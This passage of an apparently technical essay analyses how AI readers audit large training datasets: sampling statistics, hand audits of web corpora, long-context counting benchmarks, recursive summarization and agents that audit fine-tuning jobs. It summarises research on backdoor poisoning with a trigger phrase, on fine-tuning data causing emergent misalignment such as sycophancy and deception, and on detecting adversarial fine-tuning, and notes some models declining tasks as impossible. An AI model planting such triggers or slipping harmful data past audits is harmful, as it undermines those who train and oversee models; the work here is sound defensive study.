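In a window with fault B, the reader with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags about 64 of 3,300 rows, or 1.94%, which is nearly twice the true rate. The correction gives (0.0194 − 0.01) / 0.94, or 1.0%.

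Without a correction, a reader's count can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the prevalence at which false alarms and misses cancel out, (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the reader above, that is about 17%. The reader overcounts rarer faults, because false alarms outnumber misses, and undercounts more common ones.

The correction requires the reader's error rates, which the auditor usually estimates from a validation set of rows with known answers. When a fault is rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity. If the auditor had measured specificity on 100 clean rows, the estimate of 1.0% for fault B would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. With 3,300 clean rows, it would be about 0.3 points. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for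 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

For fault A, the correction is nearly useless. The reader would flag 33 rows on average in a clean window and 34 in a window from the faulty dataset, but the count varies by about 6 from sample to sample. In roughly four samples out of ten, the reader flags fewer than 33 rows, and the formula returns a negative prevalence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero in such cases. To detect fault A with 80% power from the number of flags alone, the auditor would need to read more than a million rows, which is more than the dataset has.

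The correction also fails when the reader is weak. Its denominator approaches zero as the reader approaches chance, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval around the estimate can then widen sharply. If the reader flags nothing, the corrected estimate cannot rise above zero. This happened in one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five*, where the judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. An auditor who relies on an AI reader should have a person check some of the rows it passed as well as those it flagged.

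Reading errors affect a lean differently. Suppose the reader records the wrong winner in 10% of comparisons, whichever product won. The errors pull the count towards an even split, so fault C's 52% looks like 51.6%, and 80% power takes about 6,000 comparisons instead of 3,860. Errors in one direction are worse. A reader who credits the favoured product with 4% of its rival's wins, and makes no other mistakes, will make an unbiased dataset appear to have fault C. Reading more rows will make the false result look more certain. Comparing the count with the same reader's count from a reference dataset removes the problem if the reader makes the same errors in both.

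### Strata, clusters and copies

Stratified sampling can reduce the amount of reading when an auditor knows something about how a dataset divides into groups. The auditor draws a separate random sample from each group, or stratum, such as a language, supplier or topic, then weights each stratum's result by its size to estimate a figure for the whole dataset.

Stratifying by topic would greatly reduce the reading needed to test for fault C. If a keyword search can find the rows that compare products, the auditor can draw 3,860 of them directly instead of reading 38,600 rows to find that many. Stratifying also ensures that the sample includes enough rows from small groups. A uniform sample of 3,300 rows would include only about three from a supplier who provided 1,000 of the million.

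Strata can also help an auditor compare sources. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes the predecessor of HPLT 3.0, readers in 22 languages inspected 50 documents from each of four groups of web crawls, divided by age and by the archive that collected them. Unnatural text averaged around 10%, but it was about half as common in the newer crawls from the Common Crawl archive as in the other three groups. A single uniform sample might have given the same average but included too few documents from some groups to show this difference.

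Some strata are worth reading because faults are likely to be concentrated there. Šuppa and colleagues had their model read 300 documents from the 0.49% of the Slovak corpus where the automatic language identifier was least confident. From these it produced four rules that a native speaker's labels supported, compared with two from the uniform sample. Such a sample is good for finding faults but is little use for estimating how common they are elsewhere. The same limitation applies to reading only the rows that a trained classifier flags.

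Cluster sampling also uses groups, but the auditor draws some groups at random and reads rows only from those. It is convenient when the data comes in thousands of files and opening each one takes time. The drawback is that rows from one file or website tend to resemble each other, so each additional row adds less information. Statisticians express the loss through an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

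where m is the number of rows from each cluster and ρ is the correlation between rows in the same cluster. If an auditor reads 100 rows from each of 33 websites and ρ is only 0.05, the 3,300 rows are worth about 555 independent ones. If each website repeats a single page, ρ is 1 and they are worth 33.

The effect on rare faults can be much larger. Suppose the invented dataset comes in 1,000 files of 1,000 rows, and the auditor reads three whole files. If the 250 harmful answers are in 250 different files, the auditor has a 58% chance of finding at least one. If they are all in one file, the chance is 0.3%. A simple random sample of 3,000 rows from the whole dataset has a 53% chance in both cases.

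Faults in web text often cluster. The machine-generated pages in the Slovak corpus came from subdomains of a single free hosting service, Firebase. They were nearly absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of one crawl from 2023. An auditor who sampled only an older crawl would probably have missed them, and one who sampled only that 2023 crawl would have thought the problem seven times as common as it was.

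Clusters affect how uncertainty should be estimated, as well as how the sample is drawn. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compares 65,704 pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers, but the pairs come from only 82 papers. To estimate uncertainty, it repeatedly draws 82 papers at random with replacement and recalculates the result from all their pairs. Resampling individual pairs would have treated comments on the same paper as unrelated and produced an interval that was too narrow.

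Duplicates are the extreme case of similar rows. A simple random sample still gives an unbiased estimate of how many rows are faulty, counting copies. But copies weaken the evidence that a lean is not due to chance. If the 100,000 comparisons in fault C were 20 copies each of 5,000 distinct reviews, a share of 52% would be only 2.8 standard deviations from an even split, compared with 12.6 if all were distinct. A sample of 3,860 of these copied comparisons would contain only about 2,700 different reviews. The auditor should remove duplicates before testing for a lean, or treat each set of copies as one cluster.

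Large collections contain a lot of this repetition. Oepen and colleagues found that 73% of text segments were unique in the average HPLT 3.0 language, up from 52% in the previous release, largely because they had removed near-copies across all crawls for most languages. But deduplication doesn't remove different pages from the same source. In up to 25 of the smaller language collections, more than half of the documents still came from biblical websites. A thousand documents from one of these collections would be poor evidence of how people write the language.

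### Hand audits of web text

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known audit by random sampling. It examined 205 single-language portions of five public collections of web text, three of which pair sentences with their translations. The researchers drew 100 random lines from each portion, or all of them if there were fewer. One of 51 volunteers labelled each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all. Labelling a portion took between two minutes and two hours.

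The volunteers read between 0.00004% and 0.002% of the sentences in each collection, but the main findings are secure because the faults were so common. They found no correct sentences in 15 of the 205 portions, and in 87 portions fewer than half were correct. With a sample of 100 sentences, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points either way, which is enough to tell a usable portion from a worthless one. By the rule of three, if none of the 100 sentences is correct, probably fewer than 3% of the whole portion is correct. Samples of this size are poor for finding rare faults, because a fault that affects 1% of sentences has only a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 100.

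Sampling each language separately exposed the problem. The table compares two averages for the audited languages, one that counts every language equally and one that weights each language by its number of sentences.

| Collection | Languages audited | Correct, languages counted equally | Correct, weighted by size | Languages under half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
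| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

A uniform sample of mC4 would have resembled the weighted average. More than 63% of its rows would have come from the eight largest languages, whose data is nearly perfect, and the auditor would have had little reason to suspect that much of the Hawaiian portion is Twi, a language of Ghana. Neither average describes a whole collection, because the audited languages were not selected at random. Kreutzer and colleagues chose the smallest languages and those for which they could find readers.

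Many volunteers labelled languages they didn't speak. On a subset of CCAligned, their labels matched those of proficient speakers 66% of the time with six categories and 79% of the time with two (correct and incorrect). Kreutzer and colleagues take this as strong evidence that auditors needn't know a language well. That seems right for portions where nearly every line is junk, but an error rate of 21% is too high for comparing two portions of similar quality or measuring a fault that affects a few percent of lines.

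Later audits have used the same method and found the same problem. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied it to Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker read 100 random examples from each corpus. Only 1% of the sample from NLLB, which lists 8.7 million Lombard–English sentence pairs, was usable. In the Lombard part of HPLT 3.0, 12% of the sample was usable, and much of the rest was in related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. For a small corpus that people had translated by hand, 99% to 100% was usable.

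One corpus, the Lombard–English part of WikiMatrix, appears in both audits. Kreutzer and colleagues found 12% of its lines usable, and Signoroni and Rychlý found 25%. Two random samples of 100 lines from the same corpus would differ by that much only about one time in fifty, so the auditors probably applied different standards.

For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers of 23 languages inspect between 50 and 1,000 random documents each and mark pornography, extraction errors, unnatural text and text in the wrong language. Text in the wrong language was rare except in a few cases such as Bosnian, where most of the text was Serbian and the 95% confidence interval was 66% to 75%. For unnatural text in Czech, the interval was a narrow 24% to 30%, but one of two Czech readers had marked 34% of the text as unnatural and the other 1%. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error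 but not for disagreement about what counts as a fault, so a larger sample would have narrowed the interval without resolving the disagreement. Auditors can check for this by giving the same documents to two readers before enlarging the sample.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Auditors need large random samples to find harmful documents when a small, fixed number of them can do harm in a corpus of any size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when the data contained 250 of these documents, but 100 were not enough.

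To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, a random audit must read 1.2% of the corpus, the same share as for fault A. The number of documents in that share grows with the corpus. Oepen and colleagues give average lengths of 695 and 901 tokens for English documents in two large web collections. At those lengths, a corpus of 260 billion tokens holds roughly 290 million to 370 million documents, and the audit would have to read 3.4 million to 4.5 million of them. For the smallest corpus, of 6 billion tokens, it would have to read 80,000 to 100,000. A million-token window filled at random from the 260-billion-token corpus has about one chance in a thousand of containing a poisoned document.

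An AI auditor would have to read about 3.1 billion tokens for the larger audit, which would cost $31,000 at $10 per million tokens. A company training a large model could afford that, but the sample would contain only about three poisoned documents on average. An auditor with a 1% false positive rate would also flag roughly 34,000 to 45,000 clean documents. If 250 documents were also enough to poison a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, far larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, the same audit would take 390 billion tokens and cost $3.9 million.

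## Long context windows and the ability to aggregate

An AI auditor that has read a large enough sample must still add up what it read. The sample sizes for fault C assume an exact count of which product wins each comparison. A model can read a full window of 3,300 rows and still miscount, and its window size is a poor predictor of how likely this is.

### What fits and what the model can use

A model's nominal window is the maximum number of tokens it accepts. Its effective context is the longest input on which it can still do a given task to a chosen standard of accuracy, so it varies by task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to running language models, treats an advertised context length as only an input limit, because finding a passage, combining many passages and reasoning in several steps can each fail at a different length.

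Models are now very good at finding a passage in a long context. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model for the fact in that sentence. In harder versions, the tester hides several similar items and asks for a particular one, such as the second poem about some topic. On OpenAI's version with eight similar items, Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. For this task, the model's effective context is nearly as long as its nominal window.

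Aggregation means judging every relevant row and combining the judgments into one answer. To test for fault C, a model has to find the 330 or so product comparisons among the 3,300 rows in its window, identify the favored product in each, and add up the results. A needle question can be answered from the needle alone, but the evidence for fault C is spread over every comparison. Fault A is closer to a needle question because a single row of harmful instructions proves it. However, a needle test specifies what to look for, and an audit may not.

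The count also has to be accurate. In one window, fault C adds only about seven wins for the favoured product, while chance typically shifts the count by about nine. If the model's counting errors vary by the same amount, which is less than 3% of the comparisons in the window, the variance doubles and the auditor needs about twice as many comparisons for the same statistical power.

### How models score on aggregation

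In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark for aggregation with a synthetic half and a real half. For the synthetic half, they took ten collections of short labelled texts, such as spam and ordinary text messages, or positive and negative film reviews. They used two collections for development and eight for testing. They filled each document to a target length with examples from one collection, gave each example a user number and a date, and left out the labels. They chose the mix of labels at random so that a model could not guess the answer from the usual proportions.

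The simplest questions are about which label is most common or how many examples have a certain label. Others restrict the count to particular users or compare one period with another. Document lengths range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, doubling at each step, with 400 test questions at each length.

The real half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, such as how many rolls an episode contains, and fans had already recorded the answers by hand. Inputs range from one episode (55,000 tokens) to 24 episodes (1.3 million tokens). A program cannot easily split these transcripts into independent rows, because the players may discuss one spell for many turns or revise an event long after it happened.

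Most answers have to match exactly, but a numerical answer scores 0.75 raised to the power of its error. A count off by one scores 0.75, and a count off by two scores 0.56. An error of seven, which is about the whole effect of fault C in one window, still scores 0.13.

The table gives scores on the synthetic half for five models. The last column is the effective context if the auditor requires a score of at least 80%.

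| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Longest input with a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 81.9% | 62.4% | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 16,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 56.8% | 25.1% | 8,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 55.7% | 48.0% | under 8,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 47.3% | 23.1% | under 8,000 |

By this standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro could use less than 1% of its million-token window. In the revised results, 14 of the 15 models that could accept 128,000 tokens scored below 50% at that length. Scores on the real half fell too. Gemini 3 Pro went from 64.7% on one episode to 54.1% on about 175,000 tokens, and GPT-5 went from 58.7% to 36.5%.

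To find out which step fails, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label next to each example, so the models only had to find the relevant examples and add them up. Their scores rose by just 0.8 to 10.9 points, which shows that finding and combining the examples was the bottleneck. The gain was not consistently larger for longer documents, so accumulated labelling errors don't explain the decline.

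That result partly reflects the test's design, because Bertsch and colleagues chose easy labels and removed every example that two weaker models both got wrong. In a real audit, deciding which product a balanced review prefers could be much harder than recognizing spam, and labeling errors would matter more.

Models can also miscount when all the evidence is visible. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-32B, an open model, counted events in logs of software work. On 20 logs where every relevant step was visible, its accuracy fell from 100% to 85% and then 80% as the average number of events rose from 14 to 27 and 53. Most of its errors were overcounts. With only 20 logs, each drop represents only a few answers, and the smaller Qwen3-8B declined less, from 95% to 90%.

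Some of the low Oolong scores come from models that gave no answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its reasoning allowance on 64% of the synthetic questions. DeepSeek-R1 often tried to label every example one by one and ran out of tokens. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length, often describing the task as impossible, while GPT-5 attempted 83%. GPT-5.2 had done very well on OpenAI's needle test, so its success at finding passages did not carry over to counting them.

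For an auditor, a refusal is better than a wrong number, because a wrong number may carry no sign of the error. GPT-5 correctly answered 44.5% of the questions it attempted and gave wrong answers to about 46% of all the questions. Raising the reasoning setting is not a reliable remedy, because it improved GPT-5-nano's scores only on documents shorter than about 64,000 tokens.

### Agents that count with code

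Bertsch and colleagues point out that a program could have a model label each example of the synthetic half separately and then count the labels itself. Several teams have since built agents that work roughly this way. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes models that write code to cut up a long input and call a language model on the pieces. On Oolong, such an agent labelled the text line by line, while a version that could write code but not call a model had to rely on keywords. Keywords would help little with fault C, because they don't reliably show which product won.

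*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) goes further and gives each piece to a complete agent with its own files and tools. One of the Oolong documents contains 1,772 entries in 536,000 tokens, or about 300 tokens per entry, the same as a row in the invented dataset. The main agent writes a script that distributes the entries to the other agents and combines the findings they write to a shared file. The table compares this design with earlier methods on 199 synthetic questions, with documents of up to 4 million tokens.

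| Method | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the document directly | GPT-5 | 59.2% |
| Recursive calls to a model | GPT-5 | 64.4% |
| A single coding agent | GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| A script that hands entries to other agents | GPT-5 | 81.4% |
| A script that hands entries to other agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% |

The Claude version still scored 76.7% at 4 million tokens, though Lumer and Paul had only 14 to 16 questions at each length. The GPT-5 version was still weaker on numerical answers, scoring 69% on these and more than 86% on questions about labels, users and comparisons. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which takes off a quarter of the marks for an error of one. An auditor counting thousands of product comparisons could ignore an error of that size if it didn't consistently favour one product.

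A newer model shows the same pattern. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 synthetic Oolong questions at 128,000 tokens when it read the documents directly, and 70% to 86% when it worked through various agent programs. The best program cost about 22 cents per question. With only 50 questions, the margin of error on the 64% is about 13 points either way, so that score is not clearly higher than Gemini 3 Pro's 62.4%. Models have improved since then and may now be better at direct reading.

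These agents make a large difference when an audit is checking for a lean that somebody already suspects, but their design matters. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) reports that recursive agents running on a small open model handed large counting jobs to other model calls, which counted unreliably. None of the agents it tested scored above about 15% on Oolong's real half. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that errors in labelling the pieces and merging the results compounded as documents grew longer. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeats the recursive experiments with two other open models, reports that models can make redundant calls that cause long delays and badly formatted answers.

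An auditor looking for fault C can avoid counting and merging errors by having an ordinary program do all the adding. Then the only errors left are the model's misreadings of single rows.

### Predicting what training on a dataset will do

Every Oolong question specifies what to count, but an auditor often has the vaguer task of judging whether a dataset will harm a model trained on it. Fine-tuning a model on data with one narrow flaw, such as business advice that flatters the user, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. This effect, called emergent misalignment, means an auditor can't infer the damage from the data's subject alone.

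Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether AI auditors can predict such damage before training. Each forecasting question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset of 1,000 rows will increase one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To find the true answers, they fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions per misbehaviour before and after training. The answer to a forecasting question is yes if the model chose the bad option significantly more often after training, and the increase was larger than harmless data would produce in that model. The main test has 426 forecasting questions, and the answer to about 22% of them is yes.

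Chen and colleagues score the forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Seventeen frontier models, each shown 100 rows of the dataset, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a version of the test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

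A system that divides the work reached 0.801. It has three stages:

1. An auditor, GPT-5, examines the dataset with tools that draw random rows, search the text and count terms. It can request all 1,000 rows but typically samples 100 to 200, and it writes a report of at most 200 words.
2. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the report and some of the rows. It scores how coherently the data pushes towards each kind of misbehaviour, and the system averages five such readings.
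3. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines four numbers. They are the score for the misbehaviour in question, the dataset's highest score for any misbehaviour, how often this misbehaviour emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs, and how often the model chose the bad option before training.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an AUROC of 0.785 when given the same four numbers in its prompt, though with less accurate probabilities, so the fitted formula is not the main reason for the better ranking. The system also achieves much of its performance without reading the dataset. A version that used only the last two numbers, which don't require reading any data, scored 0.736, higher than any of the frontier models that had read 100 rows. Reading helps more clearly when the forecaster has to rank datasets by their risk of causing one particular misbehaviour, where it raised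 the average AUROC from 0.70 to about 0.80.

Showing the models more than 100 rows didn't help. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 previews of 50, 100, 200 and 350 rows and measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Both models did best with 100 rows, scoring 0.083 and 0.105 respectively, and slightly worse with 200 or 350.

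This is weak evidence about reading in general, because the comparison covers 136 forecasting questions about only two datasets. One consists of accurate answers about health and the other entirely of sycophantic business advice, so 50 rows already give a good idea of the rest. The result might differ for a dataset in which one row in a thousand is faulty.

The experiments' most serious limit for auditors of large collections is that their datasets are small. A sample of 100 to 200 rows is 10% to 20% of these datasets but 0.01% to 0.02% of the invented one. A sample of that size from the invented dataset would contain, on average, one or two insults and 10 to 20 product comparisons, and it would have a 2% to 5% chance of including any of fault A's harmful instructions. Most of the bad data in the experiments is far more common than these faults. When Chen and colleagues mixed bad rows into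 ordinary training data, the bad rows made up at least 10% of the result. They also checked that each row in their deliberately flawed datasets contained an identifiable failure, so the experiments don't test a bias like fault C.

The outcome measure is also narrow, because a model that picks a sycophantic option in a multiple-choice test may not flatter users in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove rows from a real dataset, the models they trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, not pretraining or reinforcement learning.

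A forecast for the whole dataset can still help an auditor find bad rows. In one mixture, a quarter of the rows gave deliberately poor help with coding. A model that judged each row without the forecast caught 2% of them, or 9% with more neutrally worded instructions. With the forecast it caught 21%, presumably because it was then checking for lack of effort, which is easy to overlook in a single answer.

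### Whether larger windows would be enough

Context windows have grown quickly, but they are still far too small to hold a very large training dataset. A million-token window would have to double about eight times to hold the invented dataset and 25 times to hold DeepSeek-V4's 33-trillion-token pretraining corpus. Even if windows doubled every year, they would take 25 years to reach the size of DeepSeek-V4's corpus, and corpora would probably grow in the meantime. The gap is wider when measured by effective context. The longest input on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on Oolong's synthetic half was 32,000 tokens. In pieces of that length, the invented dataset fills 9,375 windows instead of 300, and DeepSeek-V4's corpus fills about a billion instead of 33 million.

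An auditor can find fault C from a sample, so the whole dataset doesn't need to fit in a window. A window of 10 million tokens holds about 3,300 product comparisons. If the model counts them exactly, the test has 74% power, compared with 18% for a window of 1 million. But ten windows of 1 million tokens hold the same comparisons, and a program can add up their results. If the model counts less accurately as its input grows, the ten smaller windows will give a more accurate total.

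Short contexts are also cheaper. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of generating text with three open models. Each token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. They also report that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when a program kept condensing their context. One way to do this is to store a long input as a file and let the model read the parts it needs. But their tests don't include Oolong. In one of the closest tests, the model has to recover 32 marked numbers from a long text, which is much easier than judging hundreds of unmarked product comparisons.

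A long window could still help a model notice patterns that nobody thought to look for, such as an odd phrase that recurs in rows thousands of places apart. A model that reads those rows in separate pieces might never connect them, because any feature it doesn't record from each piece is lost before the results are combined. A long window would be less likely to help with fault C, because a product that wins 52% of its comparisons doesn't stand out unless the model is already keeping count.

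## Summarizing a dataset in chunks

An auditor who wants a model to read every row can use recursive summarization. A program cuts the dataset into chunks that fit in a context window, and a language model writes a short summary of each. If the summaries together are too long for one window, the program groups them and the model summarizes each group. The program repeats this step until a single summary covers the whole dataset.

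The invented dataset divides into 303 chunks of 3,300 rows, with 100 rows left over. If each summary is 500 tokens long, the 303 summaries total about 150,000 tokens, and one more step combines them. DeepSeek-V4's pretraining corpus would need four rounds of summarizing, which would produce 33 million summaries, then 16,500, then nine, then one.

Recursive summarization covers every row, so an auditor can't miss a fault through an unlucky random sample. But it passes prose rather than counts from one level to the next. If a product wins 171 comparisons in one chunk and 168 in the next, a program can add the counts to get 339, but it can't add two statements that the reviews look balanced.

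### How summaries lose a lean

Among the 330 or so product comparisons in a chunk, fault C adds 6.6 wins on average, while chance typically shifts the count by about 9.1. The expected z-score, which is the distance from the unbiased figure in standard deviations, is therefore about 0.73. For m comparisons it is

(0.52 − 0.50)m / (0.5√m) = 0.04√m.

The z-score for all 100,000 comparisons is about 12.6, which is a very strong signal. Splitting the dataset into 303 chunks divides the z-score by √303, or about 17.4, leaving each chunk with a z-score of about 0.7, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

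Suppose the model that summarizes each chunk counts perfectly and mentions every lean with a z-score above 2. It will mention fault C in about 31 chunks, compared with about 7 by chance in unbiased data. The other 272 summaries don't mention fault C, so a model told to report the common themes of all 303 will drop it. An auditor who counted the mentions would do much better, because 31 is about nine standard deviations above 7. In this idealized case, most of the evidence survives the chunk summaries and is lost when a model merges them.

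A real summary has no room for every lean with a z-score above 2, because about 230 of 10,000 possible leans would exceed that level by chance in each chunk. If the model mentions only the ten strongest, a lean needs a z-score of about 3.1 to be included. Fault C then appears in about 3 of the 303 summaries, but about 37 meaningless leans appear in three or more, so counting mentions no longer helps much in identifying the fault.

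The table shows how chunk size affects the result, again assuming that the model counts perfectly and mentions every lean above 2.

| Rows per chunk | Number of chunks | Expected z-score of fault C in a chunk | Chunks that mention the lean, with fault C | Chunks that mention it by chance in unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.13 | 148 | 107 |
| 3,300 | 303 | 0.73 | 31 | 7 |
| 33,000 | 30 | 2.3 | 19 | 0.7 |

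For fault C to reach a z-score of 2 in an average chunk, the chunk must hold 2,500 comparisons, which takes 25,000 rows, or 7.5 million tokens. The largest context windows could hold that much, but the Oolong results make it doubtful that a model could count that many comparisons accurately in one reading.

Summaries preserve concentrated faults much better. Every chunk contains about 33 of fault B's insults, so nearly every summary should mention them. Fault A's 250 harmful answers fall in about 170 of the 303 chunks. Even if the model noticed only a tenth of these answers, about 25 would reach the summaries. The final step could still drop them if the model is told to look only for common themes, so an auditor should also ask for serious isolated problems.

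Merging can also remove an explicit warning. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested whether AI agents passing on information keep a marker that it is unverified. One summarizing step lost the marker's meaning entirely in 10% to 13% of cases, and compression into an agent's memory lost it far more often. The task differs from a dataset audit, but if each merge had the same loss rate, a warning from a single chunk of DeepSeek-V4's corpus would have only a 66% to 73% chance of surviving the three merges above it.

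### Passing counts upward

An auditor who already suspects a lean toward one product can preserve the evidence by counting each product's wins in every chunk and using a program to add the counts. The totals give the same z-score as the full dataset, 12.6, however many chunks there are. With all 100,000 comparisons, the test has 80% power to detect a lean as small as 50.4%.

The program must count the same features in every chunk, so the auditor has to name them in advance. If a model first detects product preferences in chunk 200, the program has no counts of them for the first 199 chunks and must process those chunks again.

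In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared summaries with counts on the same data. They had trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and wanted to know how its behaviour changed during training. In one method, recursive summarization, a model reduced each game record from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then combined every 36 of these summaries into a single 10,000-token summary. Each final summary covered about 1.8 million tokens of play. Claude Opus 4.5 read the final summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about what had changed.

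The other method used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognizable concept. Yan and colleagues ran the game records through a model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that became more or less common during training. They then had a language model group similar features into broader hypotheses, such as the adoption of a Napoleonic persona.

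To test the hypotheses, the researchers showed an AI judge two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. They counted a hypothesis as useful if reading it made the judge significantly more accurate. Three developers of the training environment also rated hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them.

| Source of hypotheses | Useful to the AI judge | Developers' rating for helpfulness | Developers' rating for clarity |
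|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive summaries | 3 of 14 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The developers thus gave the highest ratings to the hypotheses that did worst in the test, which is a reason for caution in judging an audit by how sensible its summary sounds. However, the test favoured counted features because its excerpts were only 250 tokens long. The summaries tended to describe strategies that develop over a whole game, such as a growing alliance against Germany, and a short excerpt may not show these at all.

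### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini measured what recursive summarization adds to an audit. Their agent gives each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor on eight harmful and five benign jobs, and ran 20 independent audits of each job for every combination of tools.

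The summarizing tool divides the dataset into chunks of 100 rows. Claude 3 Haiku, a cheaper model, reads each chunk with instructions to output only the suspicious rows, word for word. Another instance turns the results into a short report with an overall risk assessment, and the auditor receives both the report and the chunk results. The tool therefore picks out suspicious rows and does not describe tendencies. It suits faults A and B but should return nothing for fault C.

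The table gives the share of harmful audits that the agent detected at three false positive rates. The safety test consists of 330 harmful requests. In the tailored version, the auditor can adapt the requests to what it has seen in the data.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading single rows | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
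| Reading rows and querying the models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Rows, queries and standard safety test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Rows, queries and tailored safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Rows, queries and recursive summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Rows, queries, tailored test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| Rows, queries, tailored test, summary and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

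At a 1% false positive rate, adding the recursive summary to row reading and model queries raised the detection rate from 20.3% to 43.7%. Part of the gain came from a dataset of 1,000 rows, ten of them harmful, that the agent had rarely caught by reading a few rows. An audit without the summary lasted about 24 turns, and the agent could read only one row per turn. Reading a random row on every turn would have given it only a 22% chance of seeing a harmful one. OpenAI's content filter flagged some rows in that dataset, but none of the harmful ones.

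This dataset accounts for 20 of the 160 harmful audits, or 12.5 percentage points, so it can't explain the whole 23.4-point rise in detection. The summary must have helped with other datasets too, or changed the scores of the benign jobs in a way that allowed a lower threshold.

More tools sometimes made the results worse. Reading rows alone detected 23.1% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, but adding model queries lowered this to 20.3%. Adding the summary to a set of tools that included the tailored test lowered detection from 47.7% to 4.2%. Egler and colleagues observe that an auditor with more tools also finds small weaknesses in benign models, since even harmless fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safeguards. The auditor then scores some benign jobs as high as harmful ones.

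The drop is that large partly because the benign sample was small. Five benign jobs were audited 20 times each, so a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm, and one or two high scores for benign jobs can raise the threshold enough to exclude most of the harmful ones. At a 5% false positive rate, the configuration that had detected 4.2% detected 59.5%, slightly more than the same tools without the summary. Adding the summary raised the AUROC, which depends less on individual scores, from 0.788 to 0.833 for an auditor with only rows and queries, but lowered it from 0.865 to 0.811 for one that also had the tailored test.

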